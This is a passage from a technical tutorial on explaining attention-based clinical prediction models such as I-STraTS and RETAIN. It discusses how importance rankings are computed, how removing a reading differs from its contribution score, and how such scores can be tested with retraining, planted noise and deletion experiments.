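Hypertensive diseases score more than twice as high as ischaemic heart diseases when averaged per patient, but lower when averaged per appearance. The order changes because doctors recorded hypertension about three times as often. Obesity has the highest score per appearance of any diagnosis, at 0.206, but is not among the top five per patient.

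Kwon and colleagues use the average per appearance to find codes that are strongly associated with heart failure. However, this average also depends on how many visits a patient has, because the visit weights in their model sum to one. They describe a patient with 150 visits in six months and a diagnosis of cerebrovascular disease at almost every visit. This patient's average visit weight is 1/150, so each appearance of the diagnosis probably gets a small score, even if the diagnosis has a large total contribution. This puts long-term conditions at a disadvantage, because doctors record them repeatedly.

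Means have the same weakness in I-STraTS. If a hospital's software saved every reading in a record twice, the prediction and each variable's summed contribution would not change, but each variable's mean contribution per reading would halve.

Sums also depend on recording habits, because recording one variable more often can raise its sum at the expense of the others. Suppose a record has 24 heart-rate readings and 24 other readings, all with equal weights, so heart rate has half the total weight. If the monitor saved a value every ten minutes instead of every hour, there would be 144 heart-rate readings, and their share of the weight would rise to 86% unless the network adjusted the weights. Duplicating the whole record would not change the sums.

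Some explanation methods favour rarely measured variables for a different reason. *GARLIC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network for intensive-care data that fills the gaps in a table of measurements and derives importance scores from its attention weights, though these scores are not exact contributions. Filled cells are not real observations, so the method divides each one's importance equally among the real observations of the same variable.

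Suppose that heart rate and lactate each have 24 hourly cells in a day, and that every cell has an importance of 0.01, so each variable has a total of 0.24. If 20 of the heart-rate values and only two of the lactate values are real, each real heart-rate value ends up with 0.012 and each real lactate value with 0.12.

A ranking also depends on what counts as one variable. Kwon and colleagues merged diagnoses into 268 broad categories but listed drugs by ingredient. Bisoprolol and carvedilol, both beta blockers, have average scores per patient of 0.156 and 0.047. Combined into one entry, they would score 0.203, slightly more than ischaemic heart diseases. One version of the Dublin Bay model similarly treats turbidity at each location as a separate variable.

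Bosschieter and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in a study of depressive symptoms in adolescents. The most important single variable was emotional stability, but five of the nine groups of variables scored higher. The top group, life events and childhood trauma, had only five variables among the 20 most important. Its variables were highly correlated, so the model had spread their shared signal over many small contributions.

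### Which patients count, and how much

To describe a whole population, an index also has to combine records of different lengths. Suppose lactate has a single score of 0.8 in one patient and nine scores of 0.1 in another. The mean of all ten scores is 0.17. If we average within each patient first, the mean of the two averages, 0.8 and 0.1, is 0.45. A potassium test that contributes 0.3 once in each patient would rank above lactate by the pooled mean and below it by the mean of patient averages. If we add up each patient's lactate scores, we get 0.8 and 0.9, so lactate seems to have contributed about equally to both predictions.

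Pooling gives the most influence to patients with the most readings. For a laboratory test, these are mainly the patients who seemed sickest.

How we count patients with no reading for a variable can matter just as much. In MIMIC-III, most patients had no lactate result. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have a lactate test, lactate contributes a total of 0.5 for each of them, and heart rate contributes 0.3 for all 100. If we count the untested patients as zero, lactate averages 0.2 and ranks below heart rate, but if we leave them out, it averages 0.5 and ranks above.

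Untested patients should count as zero if the average is meant to show how much lactate contributes across the whole population, because an I-STraTS record without lactate has no lactate term. RetainVis also counts absent codes as zero. Averaging over only the tested patients shows how much lactate contributes when a doctor has chosen to order the test. It does not show how much lactate would contribute if doctors tested everyone, since the untested patients would probably have more normal results.

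A simple identity connects these averages:

average per patient = share of patients with a reading × readings per tested patient × average per reading

If each tested patient in the example has two lactate readings, the average per reading is 0.25, and 0.4 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.2. The index alone does not show whether a variable ranks high because doctors measure it in most patients, because they measure it often, or because each reading contributes a lot.

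The ranking also depends on which patients are included in the average. Kwon and colleagues averaged only over people who went on to develop heart failure. Among the treatment codes, "outpatient care – established patient" had the highest average per patient, 0.286, although it records little more than a routine visit. They had matched each case with ten controls who had a similar number of visits, so this code was probably common among the controls as well. Separate averages for cases and controls would have shown whether the code helped the model distinguish the two groups.

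### Shares of each prediction

In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention*, De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020) used RETAIN to forecast blood glucose for 12 people with diabetes. The model predicted glucose 30 minutes ahead from three hours of glucose values, carbohydrate intake and insulin doses, in five-minute steps. Each contribution was therefore a part of the predicted glucose level, not of the log-odds.

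The absolute normalized contribution was proposed as an alternative to simply averaging the contributions, for two reasons. The same variable can contribute positively in one situation and negatively in another, so its average may be misleading. Contributions also tend to be larger when the prediction is large, which gives extreme predictions too much influence. The absolute normalized contribution divides the absolute contribution of each input by the sum of all absolute contributions to the same prediction, so the shares for each prediction add up to 1.

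De Bois and colleagues computed both the mean and the maximum share of each input over all test predictions. Insulin doses are rare, so their mean share can be small even if they sometimes matter a great deal, and the maximum reveals such cases. Carbohydrate and insulin values stopped contributing after about 40 minutes and glucose values after about 60.

This shows how RETAIN used the data, not how long past glucose levels remain informative. Other models in the group's earlier studies benefited from more than an hour of history. RETAIN was also slightly less accurate than the two other deep networks in the comparison. On the data from people with type 1 diabetes, its typical error (root mean square) was 20.3 mg/dL, against 19.7 and 19.3 for the others. De Bois and colleagues suggest that RETAIN cannot use a longer history efficiently.

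Shares give every prediction equal influence, including those to which no input contributed much. The following invented example has two patients.

| | Lactate | Heart rate | All other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute contribution, patient A | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Absolute contribution, patient B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Average contribution | 1.02 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Average share | 30% | 37.5% | 32.5% |

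Lactate ranks first by average contribution but last by average share, because patient B's contributions, though tiny, affect the average share as much as patient A's. Converting to percentages cannot change the ranking in the Dublin Bay study, because Shoari Nejad and colleagues average first and then divide every variable's average by the same total.

Tomioka and Yoshimura kept the original units for PatchDecomp's electricity forecasts. A patch's importance in a forecast is the sum of its absolute contributions to the 24 hourly prices. A patch that raises 12 prices by 2 and lowers the other 12 by 2 has an importance of 48, even though its signed contributions sum to 0.

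They also drew maps of each patch's importance over the whole test set. The map they discuss highlights the previous day's prices and the forecasts of demand and generation for the coming day. Uneven measurement does not distort these maps, because hourly data always produce the same number of patches.

### The 85-year-old patient

Tipirneni and Reddy illustrated I-STraTS with the 85-year-old woman whose predicted risk of death was 94%. They averaged her 380 scores by variable, keeping their signs, and listed the five highest averages. LDH is an enzyme that damaged tissue releases, and RDW measures how much red blood cells vary in size.

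| Variable | Values on the first day | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 85 | 0.458 |
| Lactate | 1.7 to 6.4 mmol/L | 0.175 |
| LDH | 275 to 306 IU/L | 0.115 |
| Platelet count | 127 to 132 thousand per microlitre | 0.100 |
| RDW | 22.0 to 22.1% | 0.083 |

The figure for age is not comparable with the others. Age enters the model once, without an attention weight, so 0.458 is its entire contribution and would be the same for any other 85-year-old. The 0.175 for lactate is an average over several readings, each with a weight that depends on the rest of the record. If the software had saved all 380 readings twice, the predicted risk and the figure for age would be the same, but the average for lactate would be about 0.088.

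Comparing age with the sum of the lactate scores would be fairer. The table gives a range of lactate values, so there were at least two readings, and their scores total at least 0.35. Three readings with the same average score would total 0.525, which would put lactate above age. The arbitrary zero point of the lactate scores would still affect this comparison.

The five variables would also account for only 1.40 of the predicted log-odds of 2.75 if each of the four laboratory tests had two readings. The rest would come from the constant, the patient's sex and the 54 other variables. A vital sign with 24 readings and an average score of 0.02 would contribute 0.48, more than age, but would not appear in the table. A variable that strongly lowered the predicted risk would also be missing, because the ranking uses signed means.

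The averages also hide changes during the day. Tipirneni and Reddy's plots show that higher lactate readings had higher scores. The verbal score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, stayed at 1, its lowest value, but the model gave it more weight as the hours passed.

Tipirneni and Reddy point out that the ranking makes medical sense, because the woman died of cardiac arrest on the sixth day and high lactate and LDH levels are associated with cardiac arrest. But the model predicted only her death, not its cause, and lactate rises in many severe illnesses. A plausible ranking for one patient is weak evidence that the method works in general.

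### A default, and what to report with it

For a population ranking, a good default is the average absolute net contribution. For each record p, add up all the scores of variable v, with their signs, to get the net contribution C_pv. Then average the absolute values over all P records, counting zero where the variable has no reading:

importance of v = (|C_1v| + |C_2v| + … + |C_Pv|) / P

This is Bosschieter and colleagues' group formula, with one variable's readings as the group. Positive and negative scores cancel within a patient but not between patients, and every patient counts equally, regardless of the length of their record. Age and lactate are each represented by their total contribution, so their figures can be compared once the reference point for the scores is stated. For a single patient, the equivalent is a list of each variable's net contribution with its sign.

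No single index suits every purpose, so a published ranking should include enough information for readers to calculate the others. The numbers in this example are invented, and the lactate contributions are all positive.

| Variable | Importance | Signed average | Patients with a reading | Readings per tested patient | Middle 80% of net contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.40 | +0.10 | 100% | 20 | −0.5 to 0.7 |
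| Lactate | 0.24 | +0.24 | 40% | 2 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Temperature | 0.15 | 0.00 | 100% | 6 | −0.24 to 0.24 |

Heart rate ranks first over all patients, with an average score of 0.40 compared with 0.24 for lactate. But only 40% of patients had a lactate test, and among them lactate's average is 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.60, which is higher than heart rate's. The signed averages show that lactate mostly raises the predicted risk, whereas temperature raises it in some patients and lowers it in others.

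The last column matters because an average may describe few patients well. An importance of 0.2 could mean a net contribution of 0.2 in every patient, or of 1.0 in one patient out of five and 0 in the rest. *Simultaneous forecasting of vital sign trajectories in the ICU* ranks inputs by attention weights pooled over all patients and time points, and medication comes first among the time-varying inputs. The paper lists as a shortcoming that such a ranking may not be informative about an individual patient.

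RetainVis shows the spread by lining up patients by their last visit and plotting the mean and standard deviation of each code's contribution over time. The maximum, which De Bois and colleagues used, can reveal a variable that matters only rarely, but it depends on a single prediction and tends to rise as the test set grows. A high percentile, such as the 90th or 99th, is less sensitive to one unusual record.

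The caption should specify the formula, the reference point, which patients are included, and whether patients without a reading count as zero. If the ranking combines several trained models, variation between models and variation between patients should be in separate columns.

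## What happens when an observation is removed or changed

In the four-reading example, the lactate level of 6.0 contributes 1.6 to the log-odds of 0.3. If the network pools its readings by attention, removing this reading usually does not give log-odds of −1.3, the result of subtracting its contribution. The contributions add up exactly to the log-odds for the full record, but removing a reading changes the weights the network gives to the others.

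### Two routes to the output

An observation affects the log-odds through its own term, α_k × s_k, and by changing the weights of all the other observations, which scale their terms. The contribution score includes only the observation's own term.

An observation influences the weights of the others through the softmax. In I-STraTS, it also influences them through the Transformer, so deleting one observation can change the raw number a_i of every other observation. The effect of the softmax alone has a simple formula.

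### The removal effect when the raw numbers stay fixed

Let S be the weighted average of the observation scores, which is 1.8 in the example. If we delete observation k and leave the other raw numbers as they were, the remaining weights sum to 1 − α_k. The softmax divides each of them by 1 − α_k to bring the total back to one. The new average is

S′ = (S − α_k s_k) / (1 − α_k)

and subtracting it from S gives

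fall in log-odds = α_k (s_k − S) / (1 − α_k)

A negative result means the log-odds rise. For the lactate of 6.0, the log-odds fall by 0.4 × (4 − 1.8) / 0.6 = 1.47, which lowers the predicted probability from 57.4% to 23.7%. Subtracting the contribution of 1.6 would have given 21.4%.

The table splits the change for each reading into the loss of its own term and the growth of the other terms.

| Deleted reading | Contribution | Loss of its own term | Change in the other terms | Total change in log-odds |
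|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate 2.0 | 0.1 | −0.10 | +0.19 | +0.09 |
| Lactate 6.0 | 1.6 | −1.60 | +0.13 | −1.47 |
| Heart rate 80 | −0.3 | +0.30 | +0.90 | +1.20 |
| Heart rate 120 | 0.4 | −0.40 | +0.35 | −0.05 |

The lactate of 2.0 has a positive contribution because its observation score of 1 is above zero, but deleting it raises the log-odds because that score is below the average of 1.8. The heart rate of 120 has the second-largest contribution, but deleting it changes the log-odds the least because its score of 2 is close to the average. Deleting the heart rate of 80 changes the log-odds by four times that reading's contribution.

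The discrepancy remains in longer records. With 380 readings the average weight is 0.0026, so dividing by 1 − α_k makes almost no difference, and the fall is about α_k (s_k − S). The contribution is α_k s_k, so the two are close only if S is small compared with s_k.

The same formula helps save memory in language models, which store vectors for the text they have already processed. When memory runs short, a program has to delete some of these vectors, and many programs delete those with the smallest attention weights. *CAOTE* (Goel, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that the error from a deletion is α_k / (1 − α_k) times the distance between the deleted vector and the current weighted average. Using this error to choose what to delete improved one existing method, H2O, by more than 30% on a long-text benchmark. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) uses the same calculation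 and reaches the same conclusion, that an item matters only if it has a substantial weight and its vector differs from the current output.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) found that setting a text classifier's largest attention weight to zero and renormalizing the others usually left its decision unchanged. This may be partly because removing an item, even one with a large weight, has little effect on the weighted average if the item's score is close to that average.

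### Removing several readings at once

To find out how much the prediction depends on a variable, we have to delete all its readings together. *CommitKV* (2026), another paper on memory in language models, derives the formula for a group. If m is the group's total weight and s̄ is the weighted average of its observation scores, then

fall in log-odds = m (s̄ − S) / (1 − m)

The two lactate readings have a total weight of 0.5 and an average score of 3.4, so their contributions add up to 1.7. Deleting both lowers the log-odds by 1.6, but the drops from deleting each one separately add up to only 1.38. Unlike contributions, the effects of removing individual observations do not generally add up to the effect of removing them together.

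The two heart-rate readings also have a total weight of 0.5, but their average score is 0.2, so heart rate's net contribution is only 0.1. Deleting both readings raises the log-odds by 1.6. An importance index built from net contributions would put heart rate far below lactate, even though the two variables have equally large removal effects.

The gap between an observation's contribution and the effect of removing it is especially large for near-duplicate readings. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three items whose softmax weights are 0.5, 0.5 and practically 0, and whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The first two items each contribute 0.5 to an output of 1. Suppressing either one leaves the output at 1, because the softmax moves its weight to the other. Suppressing both moves the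 weight to the third item, and the output drops to 0.

Removing observations one at a time can understate their importance when they carry similar information. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, preventing one from firing would not have saved the prisoner, so testing the soldiers one at a time makes both look innocent. The same can happen in an ICU record when a stable heart rate is recorded every hour. Deleting one of 24 similar readings may barely change the prediction, even if it depends heavily on heart rate.

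Edin and colleagues also propose a correction for explanation methods that rely on slopes. It flattens the softmax while computing the slopes to approximate the effect of suppressing several items together. The correction worked well on language models, but Fan and colleagues found that it had no advantage over other methods on clinical time series.

### The reference point cancels out

The removal formula does not depend on the arbitrary zero point of the observation scores. Subtracting a number c from every score also lowers the average S by c, so s_k − S stays the same. After the shift of c = 3 in the earlier example, the lactate of 6.0 has an observation score of 1 and contributes only 0.4. The average is now −1.2, so the removal formula still gives 0.4 × 2.2 / 0.6 = 1.47.

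The shift does change the split between the two routes. Before the shift, losing the lactate term lowered the log-odds by 1.6, and the change in the other terms raised them by 0.13. After it, losing the lactate term lowers the log-odds by 0.4, and the change in the other terms lowers them by another 1.07. Only the total, −1.47 in both cases, has a fixed meaning.

We can therefore also present a single patient's scores relative to that patient's own average S. The contributions become α_k (s_k − S), or −0.08, 0.88, −0.84 and 0.04. Each now has the same sign as the fall that the removal formula gives, and dividing it by 1 − α_k gives the exact size of the fall. Each centred score is also the slope of the output with respect to the raw number a_k, by a formula that Edin and colleagues derive for attention in general.

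The disadvantage is that the centred scores always sum to zero, so they show how the readings differ from one another but not why the patient's risk is high overall. That information moves into a separate entry for S, which differs from patient to patient.

### When the network recomputes the raw numbers

The removal formula is only approximate for Tipirneni and Reddy's I-STraTS model, because the Transformer recomputes every raw number when an observation is removed. The remaining readings keep their observation scores, but their weights can rise or fall.

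Suppose the model gave the heart rate of 120 a large weight partly because lactate was high. Without the lactate of 6.0, the Transformer might produce a lower raw number for this heart rate, so that exp(a) is half as large. The three remaining weights would be 0.2 for the lactate of 2.0, 0.6 for the heart rate of 80 and 0.2 for the heart rate of 120. Their weighted average is 0, so the log-odds would fall by 1.8. If exp(a) doubled instead, the log-odds would fall by 1.05. The contribution score is 1.6 in both cases.

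Only wide limits on the true effect of removing an observation can be worked out from the contribution table alone. The new average must lie between the lowest and highest scores of the remaining observations, here −1 and 2. Deleting the lactate of 6.0 could therefore change the log-odds by anything between a decrease of almost 2.8 and an increase of almost 0.2.

The only way to find the exact effect of removing a reading is to delete it and run the model again. This is easy with a network that takes triplets, because the shorter record is still a valid input and no value has to be filled in. But it takes many more runs. For the 85-year-old woman with 380 readings, one run gives all the contribution scores, while removing each reading separately takes another 380. Removing each of her 58 variables in turn takes 58 runs, and removing every possible pair of readings takes 72,010.

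### Changing a value

The question from the start, what would have happened if the lactate had been 1 instead of 4, concerns a change in a value, not a deletion. In I-STraTS, changing the value of reading k changes its observation score from s_k to s_k′. If all the weights stayed the same, the log-odds would change by

α_k (s_k′ − s_k)

In the earlier example, the lactate of 6.0 had an observation score of 4, and an average lactate at the same hour had a score of 1.9. Replacing 6.0 with the average would lower the log-odds by 0.4 × (4 − 1.9) = 0.84. The reference point cancels out, as it does with deletion.

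But a normal result would probably also get a different weight. If exp(a) for this reading halved and the other raw numbers stayed the same, its weight would fall from 0.4 to 0.25, and the average would fall by 1.08 to 0.725. The other raw numbers could also change, because the value of one reading affects how the Transformer processes the rest.

The fixed-weight calculation sometimes gets the direction of the change wrong. This can happen with platelets in I-STraTS, where a low count is the warning sign but can have the lower observation score. Suppose a low count has a score of 0.5 and a weight of 0.6, a high count would have a score of 2.5 and a weight of 0.1, and the other readings have an average score of −1 in both cases. Replacing the low count with the high one lowers the time-series part from −0.10 to −0.65. Keeping the weight at 0.6 would instead give a rise of 1.2.

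In the poison-and-antidote example, the observation scores do not depend on the values, so the fixed-weight calculation predicts no change when "poison present" becomes "poison absent". But for a patient who took no antidote, the log-odds fall from 0.5 to −0.5, entirely because the weights change.

### What RETAIN's definition of influence holds fixed

Choi and colleagues define a code's contribution by how the output would change if the input changed while α and β stayed fixed "as the attention of doctors". Under this assumption, removing a code from a visit lowers the log-odds by exactly its contribution. The α weights don't need renormalizing, because they belong to visits and the visit remains in the record.

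The assumption leaves out the fact that the same code helps determine α and β. The slope of the log-odds with respect to the input x_jk has two parts:

slope = α_j W(β_j ⊙ W_emb[:,k]) + (sum over all visits i of W(r_i ⊙ v_i))

Here r_i is the slope of the product α_i β_i with respect to x_jk. The part before the plus sign is the coefficient in RETAIN's contribution formula. The sum after it is the code's influence through the weights, which the definition sets to zero.

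RETAIN processes visits backwards, so a code can change both α and β at its own visit and earlier ones, but only α at later visits.

This influence can be large. In the invented example from the section on RETAIN's design, a change in β moved a code's contribution from 0.56 to −0.24. If adding a drug at a later visit caused this change, the drug would lower the log-odds by 0.80 through the older code alone, and the drug's own contribution score would not include any of that decrease.

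Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, study models that multiply each input by a coefficient that a network computes from the whole input. They argue that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. To address this, they add a training penalty for the difference between the model's actual slopes and the slopes its coefficients imply. For RETAIN, this difference is the sum over visits in the formula above.

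A strong penalty makes the model behave almost like a linear one for small changes around each input, but it may reduce accuracy. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Tipirneni and Reddy trained their models with such a penalty. The penalty would give less assurance about deletions because they are large changes, and the smallest possible change to a diagnosis code is to remove it completely.

### Two experiments on one patient

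Choi and colleagues edited the record of the patient whose predicted risk of heart failure was 24.7% and ran RETAIN again. The patient had several visits for skin problems, then visits with an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries, and was finally diagnosed with heart failure. In the original record, the recent heart codes contributed most to the prediction and the skin codes contributed little.

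In one experiment, researchers reversed the order of the visits, so that the heart problems came first and the skin problems last. The predicted risk dropped to 9.0%, or by 1.20 in log-odds. The heart codes' contributions were still positive but smaller.

The reversed record contains the same codes, and RETAIN's visit embeddings do not include the date, so every embedding v_j is unchanged. The entire fall in predicted risk therefore comes from changes in the weights α and β. A logistic regression on code counts would have predicted the same risk for both records.

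The other experiment added antiarrhythmics and anticoagulants, which doctors use to treat an irregular heartbeat, from day 219 onwards. The predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7% (0.17 in log-odds). The drugs had negative contributions, and they also reduced the positive contributions of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit, although those diagnoses were still in the record. Adding up the drugs' own contributions would therefore miss part of their effect on the prediction.

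The RetainVis tool handles such questions correctly. When a user adds or removes a code or changes the date of a visit, it runs the edited record through the whole model and displays the new risk and contributions. Kwon and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who developed heart failure but whose predicted risk was only 7.6%. An analyst removes several injuries and the related drugs, moves events closer together, and then has the tool retrain part of the model to increase the contributions of four heart-related codes. The risk rises to 60%, but the example does not show how much of the increase came from editing the record and how much from the retraining.

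RetainEX, the model behind the tool, has two embedding matrices, which also makes it easy to measure the two routes separately. Removing a code only from the input to the pooled vectors lowers the log-odds by exactly the code's contribution score. Removing it from the input to both matrices gives the full effect of removal, and the difference between the two results is the code's influence through the weights.

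### When the contribution equals the removal effect

The two quantities coincide if the weights do not depend on the other observations. The simplest case is a plain sum:

z = s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n + b

Deleting observation k lowers z by s_k, whatever else the record contains. The zero point is also fixed, as in RETAIN.

In I-STraTS, age and sex do not affect the attention weights, so replacing either with its training average removes exactly its contribution from the log-odds. If age contributes 0.5, for example, the log-odds fall by 0.5.

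GMAN, the model by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, handles each variable separately. Deleting all of a variable's readings changes the log-odds by exactly their total contribution, but the same does not hold for single readings. In the earlier example, two lactate readings had scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and the distance function gave a weight of 0.5 between them, so their contributions were 0.3 and 1.2. Deleting both lowers the log-odds by 1.5 and leaves every other variable's term unchanged.

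Deleting only the later reading lowers the total from 1.5 to 0.2, a fall of 1.3, although that reading's contribution is 1.2. Deleting only the earlier one lowers the total to 0.8, a fall of 0.7, although its contribution is 0.3. The distance function links the readings of one variable, so each reading also affects the weight of the other. When a whole variable is deleted, a match between the fall and the variable's summed contributions also requires that the designer has not grouped it with other variables.

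### The same gap in language models

Researchers who study language models face the same problem when they measure how important a model's components are. Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by the model's final weights to find how much it adds directly to the score, or logit, of the next word. Deleting the component, or replacing its output, also measures its effects through later layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that directly adds 0.5 to the logit but whose removal lowers it by only 0.2, because changes elsewhere in the model make up for the other 0.3.

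McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that the two measures disagreed in most layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. When they disabled one attention layer, the direct effect of a later one often grew. Rushing and Nanda found that such compensation is usually incomplete and varies greatly from word to word. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to a normalization step that rescales the remaining terms, much as the softmax does in I-STraTS. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute at most 4.5% to this step in the cases they checked, which involved judging statements true or false. They argue that the compensating parts already counteract the component in the intact model, so deleting it only removes what they were counteracting. Of the 81 parts they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the amount of the component's signal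 that was removed. Of those 68, 52 opposed the component and 16 reinforced it.

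## Testing the scores and the ranking

Contribution scores can add up exactly to the log-odds and still rank the variables unreliably. The ranking may change when the same team retrains the model, or a column of random numbers may rank above a real laboratory test. It makes sense to start by retraining the model, because if the ranking changes each time, there is no single ranking to test further.

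### Retraining with other seeds and other patients

A network starts training from random parameter values set by a number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in the seed usually reach similar accuracy with different parameters. The seed test trains the model five or ten times with different seeds, gives every run the same reference point, and computes the importance index on the same test patients each time.

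Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings of n variables agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 (d_1² + … + d_n²) / (n (n² − 1))

Here d_v is the difference between variable v's two ranks. Suppose one run ranks five variables as lactate, age, heart rate, RDW, temperature, and another as age, lactate, heart rate, temperature, RDW. Four variables have moved by one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. With the 129 variables of I-STraTS, many ranks near the bottom will be arbitrary, so the number of variables that appear in both top tens is often more useful than ρ. Two random lists of ten would share fewer than one variable on average.

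Credit often moves between correlated variables from one run to the next. In one run, haemoglobin might have an importance of 0.30 and haematocrit 0.02, and in the next run 0.03 and 0.29 (invented numbers). Neither variable's importance is reliable, but their total stays at 0.32, so the ranking should list them as one group.

Tomioka and Yoshimura trained PatchDecomp, the forecasting model that scores day-long patches, five times with different random seeds on each of their five electricity markets. The maps of average importance highlighted much the same patches in all five runs. The maps for the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) were less distinct and, in some markets, varied considerably between runs. They compared the maps by eye and did not compute a rank correlation. Maps averaged over a whole test set can also agree when the scores for single forecasts differ between runs.

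*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives statistics for a different kind of explanation. Its method learns a dictionary of 1,280 patterns, such as rising creatinine with falling urine output, from the internal vectors of an already trained model. A second network, the selector, then picks the patterns that matter most for each patient.

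Rankings for the same patient had an average correlation of 0.87 across runs that retrained only the selector. Across runs that also retrained the dictionary, agreement between the rankings was only 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for randomly matched patterns. The predictive model was the same in all these runs. Across predictive models with different designs, agreement fell to between 0.09 and 0.16, close to the random level of 0.06.

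Built-in scores face a harder test than the selector did, because a new seed changes the predictive model and its explanation together.

Changing the random seed shows only the variation that comes from training. To measure variation from the data, researchers can draw new samples of patients and train a model on each. They should keep each patient's readings together when sampling, because those readings are not independent. Tipirneni and Reddy trained ten models on different random halves of their labelled stays to measure accuracy, and such a set could also give ten variable rankings, one per model.

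### Planting a variable of pure noise

The next test is to add a noise variable, with random values, to every record, retrain the model and check where the new variable ranks. If it ranks above a real variable, the real variable's position means little. A single noise variable may rank low by luck, so it is better to add several. If the highest of 20 noise variables has an importance of 0.03, for example, the published ranking should include only variables with an importance above 0.03.

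In irregular records, the noise variable also needs measurement times. If it copies the times of the lactate tests, the presence of a noise measurement shows that a doctor ordered lactate, which is real information about the patient. A high score would then be a failure only if it came from the random values. If the times are random too, neither the presence of a measurement nor its value should matter.

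For this test to make sense, I-STraTS contributions must be measured against a reference point. Suppose the noise readings have a total weight of 0.05 and an observation score of 2, in a record whose average score is also 2. They contribute 0.10 to the log-odds, but deleting them would leave the log-odds unchanged if the raw numbers of the other readings stayed the same. Subtracting the average score from their score before multiplying by the weight gives the correct contribution of zero.

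The design of I-STraTS also makes noise hard to ignore. All variables share one curve for the measured value, so the model cannot learn a flat curve for the noise variable alone. To ignore the noise, it has to give the noise readings very small weights.

Richman and Wüthrich included two irrelevant variables in an artificial dataset for LocalGLMnet, their network for ordinary tables. They drew 100,000 training records and 100,000 test records with eight variables each, and computed the expected outcome as

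½ x_1 − ¼ x_2² + ½ |x_3| sin(2x_3) + ½ x_4 x_5 + ⅛ x_5² x_6

They then added random noise with a variance of 1. The formula does not include x_7 or x_8. x_7 is independent of all the other variables, while x_8 has a correlation of 0.5 with x_2. A network might therefore use x_8 as a rough substitute for x_2. Testing only with independent variables such as x_7 could not reveal this error.

On the test data, the network's mean squared error was 1.005, against 0.996 for the true formula. The difference of 0.009 means its predictions were typically within about 0.1 of the true expected values. x_7 and x_8 can therefore have distorted the predictions only slightly, though their terms could still be large if other terms cancel them out. The paper also proposes a statistical test for whether a variable's term can be dropped.

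Linear regression had an error of 1.527, not far below the 1.792 of a model that always predicts the average. It would also fail to rank these variables correctly. A straight line fitted to the effect of x_2, x_4 or x_5 has a slope of about zero, so their coefficients would be about as small as those of the two irrelevant variables.

Post-hoc methods can fail this kind of test badly. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) applies LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, to a model made of many decision trees. For one high prediction on simulated data, LIME gave the largest contribution to a noise variable. The paper notes that LIME may have described the model badly, or the model itself may have learned from the noise. Contributions that sum exactly to the prediction don't have an approximation error like LIME's, so once the reference point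 is settled, a large score for a noise variable suggests that the model learned from the noise.

Knockoffs are a stricter version of planted noise. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable. It has the same correlations with the other variables but adds no information about the outcome. The real variable has to score clearly higher than its knockoff, which would expose a case like x_8. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a survey, cites several versions for neural networks. In hospital records, a realistic knockoff would also have to match the times when doctors order tests.

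### Deleting high-scoring and low-scoring inputs

Deletion tests compare the scores with what happens when parts of the input disappear. Let p be the predicted probability of the outcome, and let f be the fraction of observations with the highest scores:

comprehensiveness(f) = p(full record) − p(record without the top f)

sufficiency(f) = p(full record) − p(top f alone)

If the scores are faithful, comprehensiveness should be high, because the deleted observations mattered. Sufficiency should be close to zero, because the top-scoring observations alone are enough to reproduce the prediction. Researchers often average comprehensiveness over several values of f and call the result the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The scores fail the test if deleting the top-scoring observations changes the output no more than deleting random ones, or if deleting the lowest-scoring observations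 changes it a lot.

In a model with softmax weights, the full invented record of four readings gives a probability of 57.4%, and the lactate of 6.0 has the highest contribution. If the raw numbers stay fixed, deleting this reading lowers the probability to 23.7%, so comprehensiveness is 0.34. Keeping only this reading gives it all the weight and raises the probability to 92.4%, so sufficiency is −0.35. A negative sufficiency is no better than a positive one of the same size, since the prediction from this reading alone is far above the original.

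Deletions can also cancel each other out. Removing the heart rate of 80 raises the probability by 24 percentage points, and removing the lactate of 6.0 lowers it by 34. Removing both lowers it by only 3. A test that ranks readings by absolute score may delete both, and the small change would wrongly suggest that neither matters. It is better to delete the readings with the most positive scores and those with the most negative scores in separate runs.

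Exact contribution scores can fail a deletion test even when they are computed correctly, because deleting a reading also changes the weights of the others. The test therefore shows how well the scores predict the effect of removing a reading.

Tomioka and Yoshimura carried out such a test on PatchDecomp's scores. Their measure is the average absolute change in the forecast price over all T test windows and H forecast hours:

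AOPCR(k) = (sum of |original forecast − forecast after deleting the top k%|) / (T × H)

One test of PatchDecomp's scores deleted 5% to 15% of the input, or roughly two to seven of the 47 patches, by replacing the values with each variable's mean over the test data. In all five markets, deleting the patches with the highest contributions changed the forecasts more than deleting random patches, so the scores identify patches that matter to the model.

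The changes were also larger than those in TFT's forecasts when the inputs TFT ranked highest were deleted. This comparison is less informative because the two models differ. TFT might react less to any deletion, and the experiment did not include random deletions for TFT, which could have shown whether it does.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

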